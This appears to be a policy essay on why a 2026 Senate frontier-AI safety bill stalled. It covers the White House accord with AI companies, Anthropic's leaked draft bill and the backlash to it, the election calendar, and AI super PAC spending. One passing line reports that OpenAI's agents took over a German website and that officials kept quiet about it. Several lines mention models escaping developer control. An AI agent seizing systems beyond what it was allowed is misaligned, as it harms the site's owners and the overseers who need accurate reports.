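The administration had informal ways to punish a company that broke its promises. It was already in a dispute with Anthropic, which the Pentagon had tried to label a security risk. But such pressure depends on the president wanting to use it, and Trump had just told the country that the danger was a hoax. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summarized the terms for the companies as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." The same day, Trump signed an executive order replacing the term "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence," according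 to the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026).

### Did the accord weaken the case for a law?

Opponents of a law could cite the accord as a reason not to pass one, and Johnson did. Asked outside the White House about Congress, he promised "steady hands at the wheel" but did not commit to writing any legislation. Instead he praised the industry's principles and their "layers of internal and external review." A Republican senator who did not want to vote on AI could now argue that Congress should wait to see whether the accord worked.

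The accord did little to weaken the substantive case for the Senate bill. Most arguments for the bill concerned what happens when a company wants to release a model that outsiders think is dangerous, and the accord left the decision about release with the company. Amodei, who had just signed the accord, told reporters that "the mechanism, how we address those risks is still under discussion."

The signers of the accord also conceded that Congress or regulators might eventually have reason to make the same steps mandatory, which supporters of a law could use. Trump signed it two weeks after writing that AI needed no guardrail except himself. The steps included outside audits, which the House bill would also require. Tillis could have seen the accord as the first stage of his own plan, although he told reporters that day that he doubted one meeting could solve AI regulation.

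The accord did not cause the standstill, which Everett and Gold had reported at 4:43 that morning, before the lunch. The senators had known since September 15 that a meeting was coming, so one of them might have wanted to see what it produced before making concessions, but there is no direct evidence of this.

### From October to just after the election

Trump's tone softened in the following weeks. On October 4 he announced a task force called the "Super Intelligence Force," led by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, according to the Washington Examiner's *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force'* (2026). The announcement suggests that he didn't think the risk was entirely fake, but the task force also let him show that he was acting without Congress. He put an intelligence official in charge, while the senators' draft relied on the commerce secretary.

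In early November, around the time of the election, Trump said "I don't mind guardrails," as long as they did not leave the United States far behind China (Reuters, *Trump says AI risks can be managed*, 2026). On November 19, he told foreign leaders that AI's "bad elements" needed careful management but that "we oppose any form of robust regulation" (Bloomberg, *Trump warns against robust regulations*, 2026).

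These statements are compatible if "guardrails" means modest rules. Trump might have accepted a law limited to biological and nuclear weapons, especially if it overrode some state laws, which his December 2025 executive order had also tried to restrain. He would almost certainly have considered a strong power to block models, or Cantwell's requirement of an audit before every release, to be "robust regulation." His later remarks therefore left some chance that he would sign a narrow bill in the lame-duck session.

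### Did opposition from the White House stop the talks?

There is no clear case of a negotiator blaming Trump. Cruz told Everett and Gold that the problem was the lack of bipartisan agreement. Thune came closest on September 15, when he wondered about the bill's traction "with everything going on right now," but he did not mention Trump. Neither man had much to gain from publicly blaming his own party's president, so their silence is only weak evidence that Trump did not matter.

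The anonymous sources could speak more freely. Rozen's sources described disputes over the bill's terms. Only one report cited sources who blamed an outsider for holding up a deal, and they named Anthropic, not the White House. Newsquawk's *US Senators Thune (R), Cruz (R) and Klobuchar (D)* relayed that account from Punchbowl.

The dates also suggest that the September 14 posts were not the original cause. On September 11, Gold had already reported disagreements over how far to go, and the senators had been stuck on similar questions in early August. Thune's drop in confidence between Monday and Tuesday fits the theory that the posts hurt the bill. But ABC News had reported on the posts by mid-morning on Monday, so Thune may already have known about them when he told reporters that the bill would come "hopefully soon."

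Dates are less useful for judging Trump's opposition as a whole, because it began long before the posts. He revoked President Biden's AI order when he returned to office in 2025 and did not issue a fuller order of his own until June 2026. Throughout their talks, the senators faced the risk that he would reject their bill.

A veto threat would not explain the missing text either, since a veto comes only after Congress passes a bill. Senators often introduce bills that the president opposes, partly to show where they stand. Republicans kept pushing such bills after Trump's posts. A letter from Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal demanding a vote on their testing bill became public the next day, and John Kennedy planned to bring up the kill switch bill the day after that. On the same day Trump called the danger a hoax, Thune himself called for Congress to act.

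A possible veto would have mattered more after the bill was introduced. An override would take 67 senators if all 100 voted, so even with the whole Democratic caucus the sponsors would have needed 20 Republicans. Waiting for the lame-duck session increased the risk. If Congress passes a bill and then adjourns for good within ten days, not counting Sundays, the president can block the bill by leaving it unsigned, and Congress has no chance to override. The president could have blocked a bill passed in the last days of December this way.

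Cruz had reason to consider the president's position early, because he wanted his AI markup to cover bills that could become law, which normally requires the president's signature. Duball wrote in July that the administration's sign-off was likely the last step before Cruz could confidently bring Marsha Blackburn's AI package to his committee. If Cruz applied the same test to the three senators' draft, the White House could have delayed its markup without threatening a veto.

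Trump's opposition could also have made the senators less willing to compromise, since each side had less to gain from a deal if he was likely to veto the bill. Klobuchar would have had to ask other Democrats to give up some state laws in return for federal powers that Trump might veto or that his commerce secretary might never use. Cruz and Thune would have had to accept a stronger blocking power than many Republicans liked and defend it against their own president. This reluctance could explain why the senators did not settle their August disputes in September, but no one involved has publicly described the bargaining that way.

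## What did the AI companies want from the bill?

Gold reported that by September 10, frontier labs and advocacy groups were already giving congressional staff comments on the senators' unpublished text. This is common because few Senate aides know how a lab tests a model or how long an audit would take, but it also lets companies oppose a clause before most people know it exists. Gold did not name the labs or describe their comments, so the best evidence of what they wanted is what OpenAI and Anthropic told Congress elsewhere.

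### OpenAI's appeal to Congress

On September 9, OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, Chris Lehane, urged Congress in a blog post to act on national AI safety rules before it adjourned. He cited OpenAI's own models and research as signs of "a new chapter in AI capabilities" and asked for "a bias toward meaningful action over policy perfection." He wrote that several "serious" proposals were already circulating and that the window for AI policy was open "for now."

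In the passages Gold quoted, Lehane did not favor the three senators' draft over the other bills or take a position on letting the government block a model. His appeal for speed was therefore of limited use to the negotiators, who already wanted to move quickly and were stuck on the kind of detail he seemed willing to leave imperfect.

OpenAI had self-interested reasons to make the appeal. It had supported taking AI regulation away from the states in 2025, and stricter state laws looked likely in 2027, so even an imperfect federal law that overrode them could have benefited the company. The post also came five days after Reuters revealed that OpenAI officials had kept quiet about their agents' takeover of a German website, so the company stood to gain from publicly asking for rules.

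David Sacks, who had advised the White House on AI, warned that safeguards for advanced systems could burden small companies and independent developers more heavily, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic CEO Says Team Turned AI Framework Into Federal Legislative Text* (2026). Cruz had made a similar complaint about smaller competitors in 2024. The objection is weaker against the Senate draft because it would have applied only to the most advanced models, which few small companies can afford to build.

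Brian Schatz suspected nearly the opposite, that companies about to sell shares to the public would not accept limits that lowered their value. If he was right, the test was how a company responded to a clause that could cost it money. OpenAI's response to the Senate draft's blocking power is not on the public record, but there is some evidence of Anthropic's.

### Punchbowl's account of Anthropic's role

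Punchbowl's sources said that Thune, Cruz and Klobuchar had been close to proposing a bill when disagreements with Anthropic put the agreement on hold, according to a brief Newsquawk summary of the report. Anthropic reportedly pushed for the bill to require public disclosures about the risks of its systems and objected to giving the Commerce Department an "ongoing injunction power." Newsquawk did not report how many sources Punchbowl had or whom they worked for.

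The date of the report is uncertain too, because Newsquawk's item is undated. One search index puts it in July, but the headlines around it include third-quarter company results and an earnings calendar for October 23, 2026. Late October is more likely, although a website can refresh the headlines next to an old item. Newsquawk also discusses whether the dispute might delay the bill "into the next session," which is a more natural worry in October than in July.

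If Anthropic raised its objections in July, it did so before the August recess, around the time Cruz abandoned his planned AI markup. Those objections may then have been one source of the disputes that were still unresolved in September.

An October date leaves two possibilities. Punchbowl's sources may have been describing September, in which case Anthropic may have contributed to the standstill that Everett and Gold reported on September 29. Or the senators may have made progress again in October before Anthropic's objections held them up. Cruz did say on September 29 that he was still working on the bill. But a hold-up in October cannot explain why the talks had already stalled by September 29.

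### Disclosure and the power to halt a model

A disclosure law requires a company to publish facts such as how it tests for catastrophic risks, what the tests found, and what went wrong after release. The government can punish a company that publishes nothing or lies. But a company that truthfully reports a dangerous model has obeyed the law and can keep selling it.

Such a law relies on other people to react. Customers can go elsewhere, researchers can check the company's claims, and people harmed by the model can use the published warnings in court. Disclosure is also fairly cheap and needs little government expertise, and a president would find it hard to use against one company. Its main weakness is that nobody may react in time. Publishing a finding in full can also be unwise if it shows that a model gives good advice on making a virus.

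A disclosure requirement could have filled a gap in the Senate draft, since none of Reuters' sources in September mentioned a duty to tell the public about risks. If the draft had also stopped California from enforcing its disclosure rules on the same risks, the public could have ended up knowing less than before. That would have been a good reason for Anthropic to want disclosure in the bill. The request was also convenient, since California already required Anthropic to publish much of this information.

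A standing power to halt a model works differently because it lets the government or a court overrule the company, even after the model's release. Suppose a model passes its tests in March, but in June outside researchers find a way around its safeguards that lets almost anyone get help with a pathogen. A power limited to approving releases would be useless by then. With a standing power, the government could make the company take the model offline until it fixed the problem, provided the company still controlled every copy.

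The drawback is uncertainty, because a hospital or software company that builds its services on a model could lose access overnight through an official's mistake. Officials could also threaten a halt at any time to pressure a company, a particular worry for Anthropic after the administration temporarily banned one of its models.

Anthropic could have wanted both disclosure and some power to halt models, since its own draft bill included such a power. Newsquawk presents the dispute as a choice between a disclosure regime favored by industry and a regulator that can intervene, but this is its own commentary and goes further than the reported facts.

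### Anthropic's leaked bill

Politico published the confidential draft on October 16. Anthropic's representatives had been pitching it to lawmakers, Politico reported, citing three people with knowledge of the efforts (Reuters, *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety bill to lawmakers, Politico reports*, 2026).

The draft would let a federal court block a model's use as well as its release if the risk passed the threshold of 50 casualties or $1 billion in damage. The danger would also have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or the model's escape from its developer's control, according to Stanciuc (2026, *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*).

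| | The senators' draft, as Reuters' sources described it | Anthropic's draft |
|---|---|---|
| Who checks the developer | Auditors sent by the commerce secretary | Outside evaluators, whom the developer can pay |
| Who can stop a model | The government, with a role for federal courts | A federal court, if the Commerce Department asks |
| How dangerous the model must be | The government considers it "unsafe" | Imminent risk above the thresholds for casualties or damage |
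| Which state rules it would override | Enforcement on certain catastrophic risks | Rules on disclosure, outside evaluation and incident reporting for frontier AI |

The word "use" is a clue to what Anthropic disliked in the senators' bill. Anthropic was apparently willing to let a court stop a model that was already on sale, so it probably did not object to every power over released models. Courts normally issue injunctions, so Punchbowl's phrase may mean that the Commerce Department could issue orders itself or get them from a court too easily. Either would have gone well beyond Anthropic's draft.

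The evaluators would register with the Commerce Department and certify their own qualifications. A developer could pay them as long as the payment did not depend on the result. The evaluators would have to report an imminent risk to the department within 72 hours, which would solve one problem with disclosure because the report would come from outside the company. But the department could never set standards for the evaluators or decide what counts as a "safe" model, Hashim reported.

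The draft covered more kinds of danger than Cruz had mentioned when he described the Senate bill. Hashim was very critical of the draft but considered it better in some respects than the House bill from Obernolte and Trahan. The draft had good provisions on the security of AI companies, and it dealt with models that escape containment and AI systems that do AI research.

### The critics' case

Safety advocates compared the draft with that House bill, which Obernolte and Trahan had introduced in July as the FRONTIER Act. Nathan Calvin of Encode said that Anthropic's draft made him "viscerally angry." His most serious charge was that the draft would probably make it harder for a court to block or restrict a frontier model than it is under existing law. Hashim reported that the draft would stop state legislatures and state courts from suspending a model because of catastrophic risk. The House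 bill had no such provision.

Only Congress could have tightened many of the draft's rules, because the draft would have barred states from doing so and given the Commerce Department no power to do it either. Nat Purser of AVERI, an AI auditing organization, argued that a law overriding state safety rules should at least create "a federal regulatory regime that can evolve in time." Hashim pointed out that Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark thought AI might be able to improve itself without human help as early as 2027. A company that believes this would find it hard to defend a law that only Congress can update.

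The writer Zvi Mowshowitz concluded that Anthropic worried more about the government enforcing rules against Anthropic than about whether the government could enforce rules against everyone. That may be unfair to the company, but it fits the draft's one-sided list of harms for the court to consider.

### Anthropic's answer

A company spokesperson at first defended the draft as containing "sensible policies we believe Congress should act on," according to TechSpot's *Anthropic wants AI models blocked only if they threaten over $1 billion* (2026). Criticism continued through the weekend, and *Anthropic's leaked AI bill sparks backlash* (Gold, 2026) described the company as on the defensive by October 20.

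Anthony Cimino, who leads Anthropic's federal affairs team, then gave a much fuller answer on X. Mowshowitz (2026) quoted it at length and replied point by point in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*.

Cimino said policymakers had wanted to see Anthropic's proposals written as a bill. The company had shared the text with "a small number of congressional offices." The text did not contain everything Anthropic wanted. Some ideas, such as those in Amodei's September essay on slowing AI development, were too new to write as legislation.

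Cimino said that Anthropic still wanted Congress to override state AI safety laws only in return for a very strong federal standard. That was close to its public position in June, when it also called for independent safety tests of the most powerful models, according to Reuters' *Anthropic urges US not to block state AI laws* (2026). Cimino admitted that the draft's wording was "not precise enough" and promised to make clearer that states could still set standards for evaluators and regulate a lab's ability to shut down a model.

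Cimino also gave a practical reason for including preemption, which was that some members of Congress had "deep reservations" about any AI law that did not limit state or federal regulation. Cruz's objection to Warner's bill had shown that this was a fair description of the problem. Mowshowitz still thought preemption was unacceptable in this draft, because its federal rules were nowhere near the very strong standard that Anthropic said it required.

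Cimino more firmly defended the court's role in blocking models, calling the power to halt a model "substantial" and saying the government could abuse it. Courts should therefore apply a meaningful standard, Cimino said, but be able to act quickly in an emergency, as they can with urgent workplace or chemical dangers. Cimino agreed that the standard should not be so high that the government could never use the power.

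The comparison with workplace safety helps Anthropic less than it seems to. Mowshowitz noted that under workplace safety law, the government can ask a federal court to restrain an imminent danger and get a temporary order before the employer knows about the request. The court hears the full argument later. Going to court first can therefore be quick, but only if a judge is willing to act on incomplete evidence. Under Anthropic's draft, the department would have to present a detailed case and the court would not defer to it, which would make a quick order harder to get.

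Mowshowitz wanted the government to be able to stop a model first, with a quick challenge in court afterward. He argued that a workplace accident is an ordinary danger, and a court can weigh the harm against the benefits of keeping the workplace open, while a mistake with frontier AI might be impossible to undo. He also took seriously the risk that the government would abuse this power. The administration had already halted Anthropic's Fable 5 model without a formal process, and he thought this had damaged relations with allies and trust in American technology. He and Cimino both wanted legal limits on the government, but they disagreed about whether a model should stay available while a judge decides.

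Mowshowitz's position is stronger for a model that people can download than for one that runs only on the developer's servers, where the choice is closer because a court can still cut off access a week later.

Cimino said that Anthropic had taken the thresholds for casualties and damage from California law, and that it was "probably time to re-evaluate" them. The thresholds would not have limited a company's liability. California uses such figures mainly to decide what a company must plan for and report, but Anthropic's draft used them to decide when a court could intervene. The summer's break-in at Hugging Face killed nobody, so under the draft a court could have acted on a similar attack only if it threatened much worse harm.

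Accounts of the draft differ on one point. Cimino said that it would not replace the government's other national security powers or its export controls, while Stanciuc reported that it barred any other agency or official from suspending a model. Both could be right if the prohibition did not cover those national security powers, but a company would test that limit in court.

Amodei went further than Cimino on December 7. He said he had not read the text and that his team had gone beyond its task by turning concepts into a complete document, EconoTimes reported. He called the preemption language too broad but said Anthropic's position on regulation had not changed. He also planned to join the company's lobbying in the coming months.

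### How could one company hold up a bill?

Anthropic had no formal power to stop the three senators from introducing their bill over its objections. If the company did put the bill on hold, at least one senator must have agreed with the company or thought its support was worth waiting for.

Cruz is the most likely to have agreed with Anthropic on the substance. When he blocked Warner's bill, he called for "independent judges," which is close to what Anthropic wanted. But he had his own reasons for this view and had long distrusted AI companies that warned about catastrophe. The administration was also in a dispute with Anthropic, so a Republican had little to gain from appearing to help the company.

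Klobuchar had more use for Anthropic's support. She needed to persuade Democrats that a narrow bill was worth passing, and an endorsement from the company best known for warning about AI could have helped. Its opposition would have made it easy for Republicans to argue that even the safety company thought the bill went too far. Anthropic also donated $20 million to a group backing midterm candidates who favored AI safety rules, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Pledges $20 Million to Candidates Who Favor AI Safety* (2026).

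A company can also delay a bill by raising a good question. If Anthropic's lawyers asked what the Commerce Department would have to prove, or how long an order could last, staff would have had to redraft the clause and show it to all three senators again. In September, that could easily have taken one of the few weeks left.

The leaked draft makes it more believable that Anthropic objected to the injunction power. Mowshowitz wrote that the company was offering the text as a template as late as September, while the senators were still negotiating. Cimino said the draft went to offices "working on these issues," which fits the three senators, although he did not name them.

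The claim that this objection put the bill on hold is much weaker, because it depends on Punchbowl's unnamed sources. If they spoke in late October, it was within days of the backlash, when Anthropic was easy to blame. A Senate aide might have wanted to blame a lobbyist rather than a senator, and a rival company would have had its own reasons to pass the story on.

Other accounts describe different obstacles without denying that Anthropic played a part. Gold reported on September 11 that the talks faced disagreements over how far to go. Roll Call emphasized Trump's opposition to regulation, and Cruz blamed the lack of bipartisan agreement. Cimino's post and Amodei's December remarks, as reported by EconoTimes, don't settle the matter because both were about the leaked draft. Cimino's post also probably came before Punchbowl's report.

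Anthropic's objection could also have been part of the disagreement Gold described. The senators had not settled who could stop a model, and Anthropic, by wanting the courts to decide, would have strengthened the position of any senator who already wanted that. If so, Anthropic made an existing dispute harder to resolve, but the talks might have stalled over it anyway.

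## How far did the election itself hold the bill back?

Cruz wanted to move forward, but said that without a bipartisan agreement any markup would have to wait until after the election. The campaign could have slowed the bill by shortening the Senate's autumn session, by giving one party a reason to wait, or by exposing senators to attacks from political groups funded by the AI industry.

### The Senate's working days

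The Senate planned to return from its 2026 summer recess on September 14 and then leave for nearly all of October and the first week of November, according to Roll Call's *Senate releases its 2026 calendar* (2025). It kept roughly to the September schedule, returning on Monday the 14th and adjourning at 11:24 p.m. on Wednesday the 30th, according to a Senate Daily Press Gallery log (2026). That is 13 weekdays at most. The Senate rarely does much on Fridays, and it didn't convene until 3 p.m. on the first Monday, so it probably had closer to ten full working days.

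Passing a frontier AI bill in September would have meant pushing aside bills that had been ready for longer. The Senate Daily Press Gallery's *Thursday, September 10, 2026* (2026) lists the opening votes, which were on a district judge and on ending debate over the cryptocurrency bill that had been waiting since before the recess. Semafor's *House calendar crunch leaves unfinished business* (2026) reported that the annual defense bill, the farm bill and the renewal of lapsed surveillance programs would all have to wait until after the election. Opponents can make senators go through the cloture procedure twice, first on whether to take up a bill and then on the bill itself, so a single contested bill can use up more than a week.

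Still, the Senate floor was less crowded than it often is in September. Congress frequently spends that month fighting over government funding, which was due to run out on September 30, but this year Thune scheduled the fight early. On July 30 he announced that a stopgap to fund the government through the November elections would reach the floor the following week (Capitol Releases, *CR vote set for next week*, 2026). The Senate approved a stopgap before leaving in August (News From The States, *US Senate leaves town for recess after passing stopgap spending bill*, 2026). It also found time in September for college sports, which Semafor had expected to be delayed.

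The calendar explains why the bill could not become law before November 3, but not why the committee never considered it. A markup needs no floor time. In August, Cruz put five child safety bills on the agenda for a single committee session. He could have marked up a frontier AI bill in one September morning if he'd had a text and the votes he wanted.

The calendar may have had a less direct effect. Negotiators compromise to meet a deadline only if they gain something by meeting it, and by mid-September nobody could expect a law before the election. A senator who gave way on the blocking power or on state laws would have faced several weeks of criticism during a campaign, with no law to show for it. The same concession after the November election would have carried less political risk.

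This could explain why the last two weeks of September produced so little, but it is a weaker explanation for the disputes that Gold reported before the Senate returned.

### Who gained by waiting?

The most direct evidence that Democrats wanted to wait is an early June Semafor report that a "broad swath of Democrats" preferred to hold off until after the election, when they could claim more of the credit for an AI law. Semafor did not name these Democrats. In the same article, Cantwell was asked whether Congress could pass something in 2026 and answered, "It's June." The report came before the Hugging Face break-in and the September warnings from AI researchers, so Democrats' views may have changed over the summer.

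By September, Democrats had good grounds to expect gains. At the end of the month, *The Washington Post* reported that they were competitive in states Trump had won by double digits (quoted in Goddard, 2026, *Senate Leaves Town Until After the Midterms*). By Election Day, polls showed almost a dozen Republican seats in play and Democrats favored to retake the Senate (Sivak, 2026, *Democrats win Senate majority for Trump's final two years*).

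Some Democrats were already planning for a majority. Semafor reported that Representative Ted Lieu sat on an internal panel working out AI policy for a possible Democratic majority. Duball cited a Punchbowl report that House Democrats wanted to set up a bipartisan AI group if they won. Representative Ro Khanna, a California Democrat, had published a plan that included certification of new models, criminal penalties for companies and a new federal agency, according to Gold. Those measures went far beyond the three senators' draft.

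Delay also hurt Democrats less than it hurt Republicans. When reporters asked Lieu whether 2027 might be too late, he answered that states would have to act in the meantime. A Democrat who turned down a weak federal bill therefore kept the existing state rules. Cruz wanted to limit state laws, so he had no comparable fallback, and each month of delay gave states more time to pass laws he wanted to override. Democrats could hold out for better terms without saying they opposed the bill.

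But waiting was risky even for them. Trump would still be president in 2027, and anyone who believed the researchers' warnings had to consider the risk of another year without a law. Lori Trahan, the lead Democrat on the House bill, told Semafor that Congress should act now because inaction would let "a couple of powerful private companies" set the rules.

Public opinion should, in principle, have pushed both parties toward passing the bill. "The public has turned against AI," Senator Gary Peters, a Michigan Democrat, told Semafor. But voters were mostly worried about jobs, children's safety and the electricity that data centers use. A law against AI-designed biological weapons would not help voters angry about their power bills. On November 3, voters rejected AI data centers in 40 of 41 ballot measures (Stan, 2026, *AI super PACs' biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*).

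So public anger gave candidates a strong reason to oppose a local data center and a weaker one to support the Klobuchar–Cruz–Thune draft. A senator who voted for the bill could still have told voters it was a vote to restrain the AI companies, whatever the bill's exact subject. But that would have worked only for senators whose supporters did not think the bill was too weak or an attack on state laws.

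Republicans in close races wanted new laws to run on. On September 30 several of them asked on the Senate floor for votes on their bills, and Democrats blocked the votes, according to the *Post* report that Goddard quotes. This shows Democrats were willing to deny Republicans a victory shortly before the election, and a bipartisan AI law with Thune's name on it might have counted as one.

On AI that week, though, Warner, a Democrat, tried to pass a safety bill, and Cruz, a Republican, stopped it. Klobuchar had also spent the month trying to write a law with two Republicans. Democrats had a general motive to wait, and some of them admitted it in June, but nobody has shown that it affected the talks on this bill. It probably mattered most for Democrats who weren't in the talks.

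### Klobuchar's campaign for governor

None of the three negotiators was seeking reelection to the Senate in 2026, but Klobuchar was running for governor of Minnesota. She launched her campaign in January, after Governor Tim Walz gave up his bid for a third term, and faced Lisa Demuth, the Republican speaker of the state House, according to the Associated Press' *Democrat Amy Klobuchar wins election for governor in Minnesota* (2026).

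There is no direct evidence that Klobuchar's race affected the talks. She was already a candidate when she promised in July to move the bill right after the recess, so the campaign by itself can't explain why that plan failed. The campaign could have taken more of her time as November approached, but she was still discussing the bill with Thune on a Saturday night in mid-September, and her staff would have done much of the drafting.

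The race also gave Klobuchar a reason to hurry that most Democrats lacked, because she could be sure of shaping the law only if the senators reached a deal in 2026. If she won, she would leave the Senate in January and someone else would write the 2027 bill, though if she lost she could stay on as a senator, possibly in the majority.

The campaign may also have made preemption harder for Klobuchar to accept. She was running for governor of Minnesota while negotiating a bill that would limit what states could do. Duball noted a similar tension for Marsha Blackburn, who was running for governor of Tennessee and, if she won, might end up backing the kind of state laws that her own package would override. But in mid-September Klobuchar was still working on a draft that restricted the states, so any tension she felt had not made her leave the talks.

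### AI money in the midterms

Two networks of super PACs, which can spend unlimited sums on elections but cannot give money to candidates, fought over AI policy in 2026. AI super PACs spent $79 million across 68 House and Senate seats, according to the tracker Tech Influence Watch (cited in Stan). The figures in the table come from Stan and from *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026), which analyzed federal campaign finance records.

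| | Leading the Future | Public First |
|---|---|---|
| Position | Light regulation, with one national rulebook that overrides state laws | Stronger safeguards |
| Prominent donors | Investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, $25 million each; OpenAI president Greg Brockman and Anna Brockman | Anthropic chief executive Dario Amodei, $1 million |
| Largest fight: the Democratic primary in New York's 12th District | More than $8.1 million against Alex Bores | About $15 million for Bores |

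Sledge reports that Anthropic also gave millions to a nonprofit associated with Public First, on the condition that the nonprofit not spend the money on elections. Describing Anthropic's $20 million donation as support for candidates may therefore be too simple.

The New York primary in June shows how campaign spending might have frightened senators. Leading the Future spent heavily to defeat Bores, a state assembly member who had co-written New York's RAISE Act, and he lost. Any member of Congress thinking of voting for strict AI rules could see that they might face similar spending and lose too.

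However, Bores got more outside help than opposition, so a supporter of regulation could expect allies as well as attacks. The winner, Micah Lasher, had also campaigned on AI safety, so the money spent against Bores did not win the seat for an opponent of regulation.

The timing also fits this explanation poorly. The two networks put $50.7 million into the primaries and then cut back sharply. In late October, Sledge calculated that only 5 percent of their direct spending had gone to contested general election races. Rick Claypool of the campaign finance watchdog Public Citizen thought the companies had "underestimated how much the public despises the data center buildout." The New York primary also came before Klobuchar's July promise and the hopeful reports of early September. If that primary had scared the negotiators off, they would have had little reason to revive the talks afterward.

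It is also unclear whether the money would have helped or hurt the bill. Leading the Future wanted a national law that overrode state laws, and the Senate draft did so to a limited extent, though the group's donors might have found the override too narrow and disliked the blocking power. Public First wanted stronger rules, which would have encouraged some Democrats to hold out for more. Cruz and Thune were not up for election in 2026, so they had less to fear from either network than a colleague in a close race did.

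Stan and Sledge trace the money to individual races, not to the three senators' negotiations. No known evidence shows that a donation or an attack ad changed the draft. The money could still have made other senators less keen to vote on AI before November, but this would be hard to detect, because a senator who wanted to avoid a vote could cite the crowded calendar.

Leading the Future had a modest effect on the election. The most it spent on a competitive general election race was $4.8 million in support of Darline Graham, the Republican Senate candidate in South Carolina, who lost to Democrat Annie Andrews. According to Stan, Sam Altman had already conceded in October that AI money in politics was clearly not working.

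### After the election

Democrats won control of the Senate, according to CBS News' *Democrats win majority in the Senate, flipping control of upper chamber* (2026) and PBS News' *Democrats take control of the Senate after winning key midterm races* (2026). Scripps News' *Democrats win control of U.S. Senate, reclaiming majority from Republicans* (2026) reported a net gain of four seats, enough for a majority of at least 51 to 49. Klobuchar became the first woman elected governor of Minnesota, as CBS News (2026) projected.

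Until the new majority took over in January, Cruz still chaired his committee, Thune still controlled the floor, and nobody had a campaign to run. If a lack of time before the election had been the only obstacle, the bill should have advanced during those weeks.

As of December 5, there was no known announcement of a markup and no known bill from the three senators. Because this relies on an absence of reports, it is less certain than the election results. But Cruz's committee had publicized its child safety markup in August, and a bill sponsored by the Senate majority leader would be hard to miss.

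The Senate was adjourned until Monday, December 7, according to the Senate Daily Press Gallery's *Senate schedule* (2026). Roll Call's calendar, published a year earlier, set December 18 as the target for finishing, which left ten weekdays, fewer than the Senate had in September. The defense bill, the farm bill and the surveillance programs had all been put off to this period. Spending also needed attention again, because the August stopgap was meant to fund the government only through the elections.

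A lack of floor time could therefore still keep the bill from passing in December. But staff can draft a bill while senators are away, and more than nine weeks had passed since the Senate left in September. Newsquawk's summary of Punchbowl's reporting, the only sourced account of the talks from around that period, attributes the stall to disagreements with Anthropic over the bill's terms and does not mention the calendar. If the three senators had agreed on a text in October, they could have introduced it on any day the Senate sat in November, even with no hope of a quick vote.

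The lame-duck session is an imperfect test, though, because the election result changed what each side could gain by waiting. Before November 3, Democrats could only hope to write the next bill. Afterward they knew they would control the committee and the floor, and Cantwell was the likely next chair. Democrats who thought the draft was too weak had even less reason to help Cruz pass it in December.

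The election result, however, gave all three negotiators more reason to finish quickly, because Cruz and Thune were about to lose the power to schedule a markup or a vote and Klobuchar was about to leave. Trump's November remarks had also left some room for a modest law. But the negotiators still needed the support of several Democrats who could now expect a better offer in a few weeks. The bill's lack of progress in November is consistent with an unresolved dispute over its terms, but also with a decision by other Democrats to wait until the session ended.

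Democrats may have overestimated what waiting would get them. With 51 seats, they would need nine Republicans to reach 60, whereas Cruz had needed seven Democrats, and they would have to find them without Klobuchar. *What happens to Amy Klobuchar's US Senate seat* (Breslin, 2026) explains how Minnesota will fill her seat under state law, but her successor will not bring her years of work with Thune and Cruz to the next round of talks.
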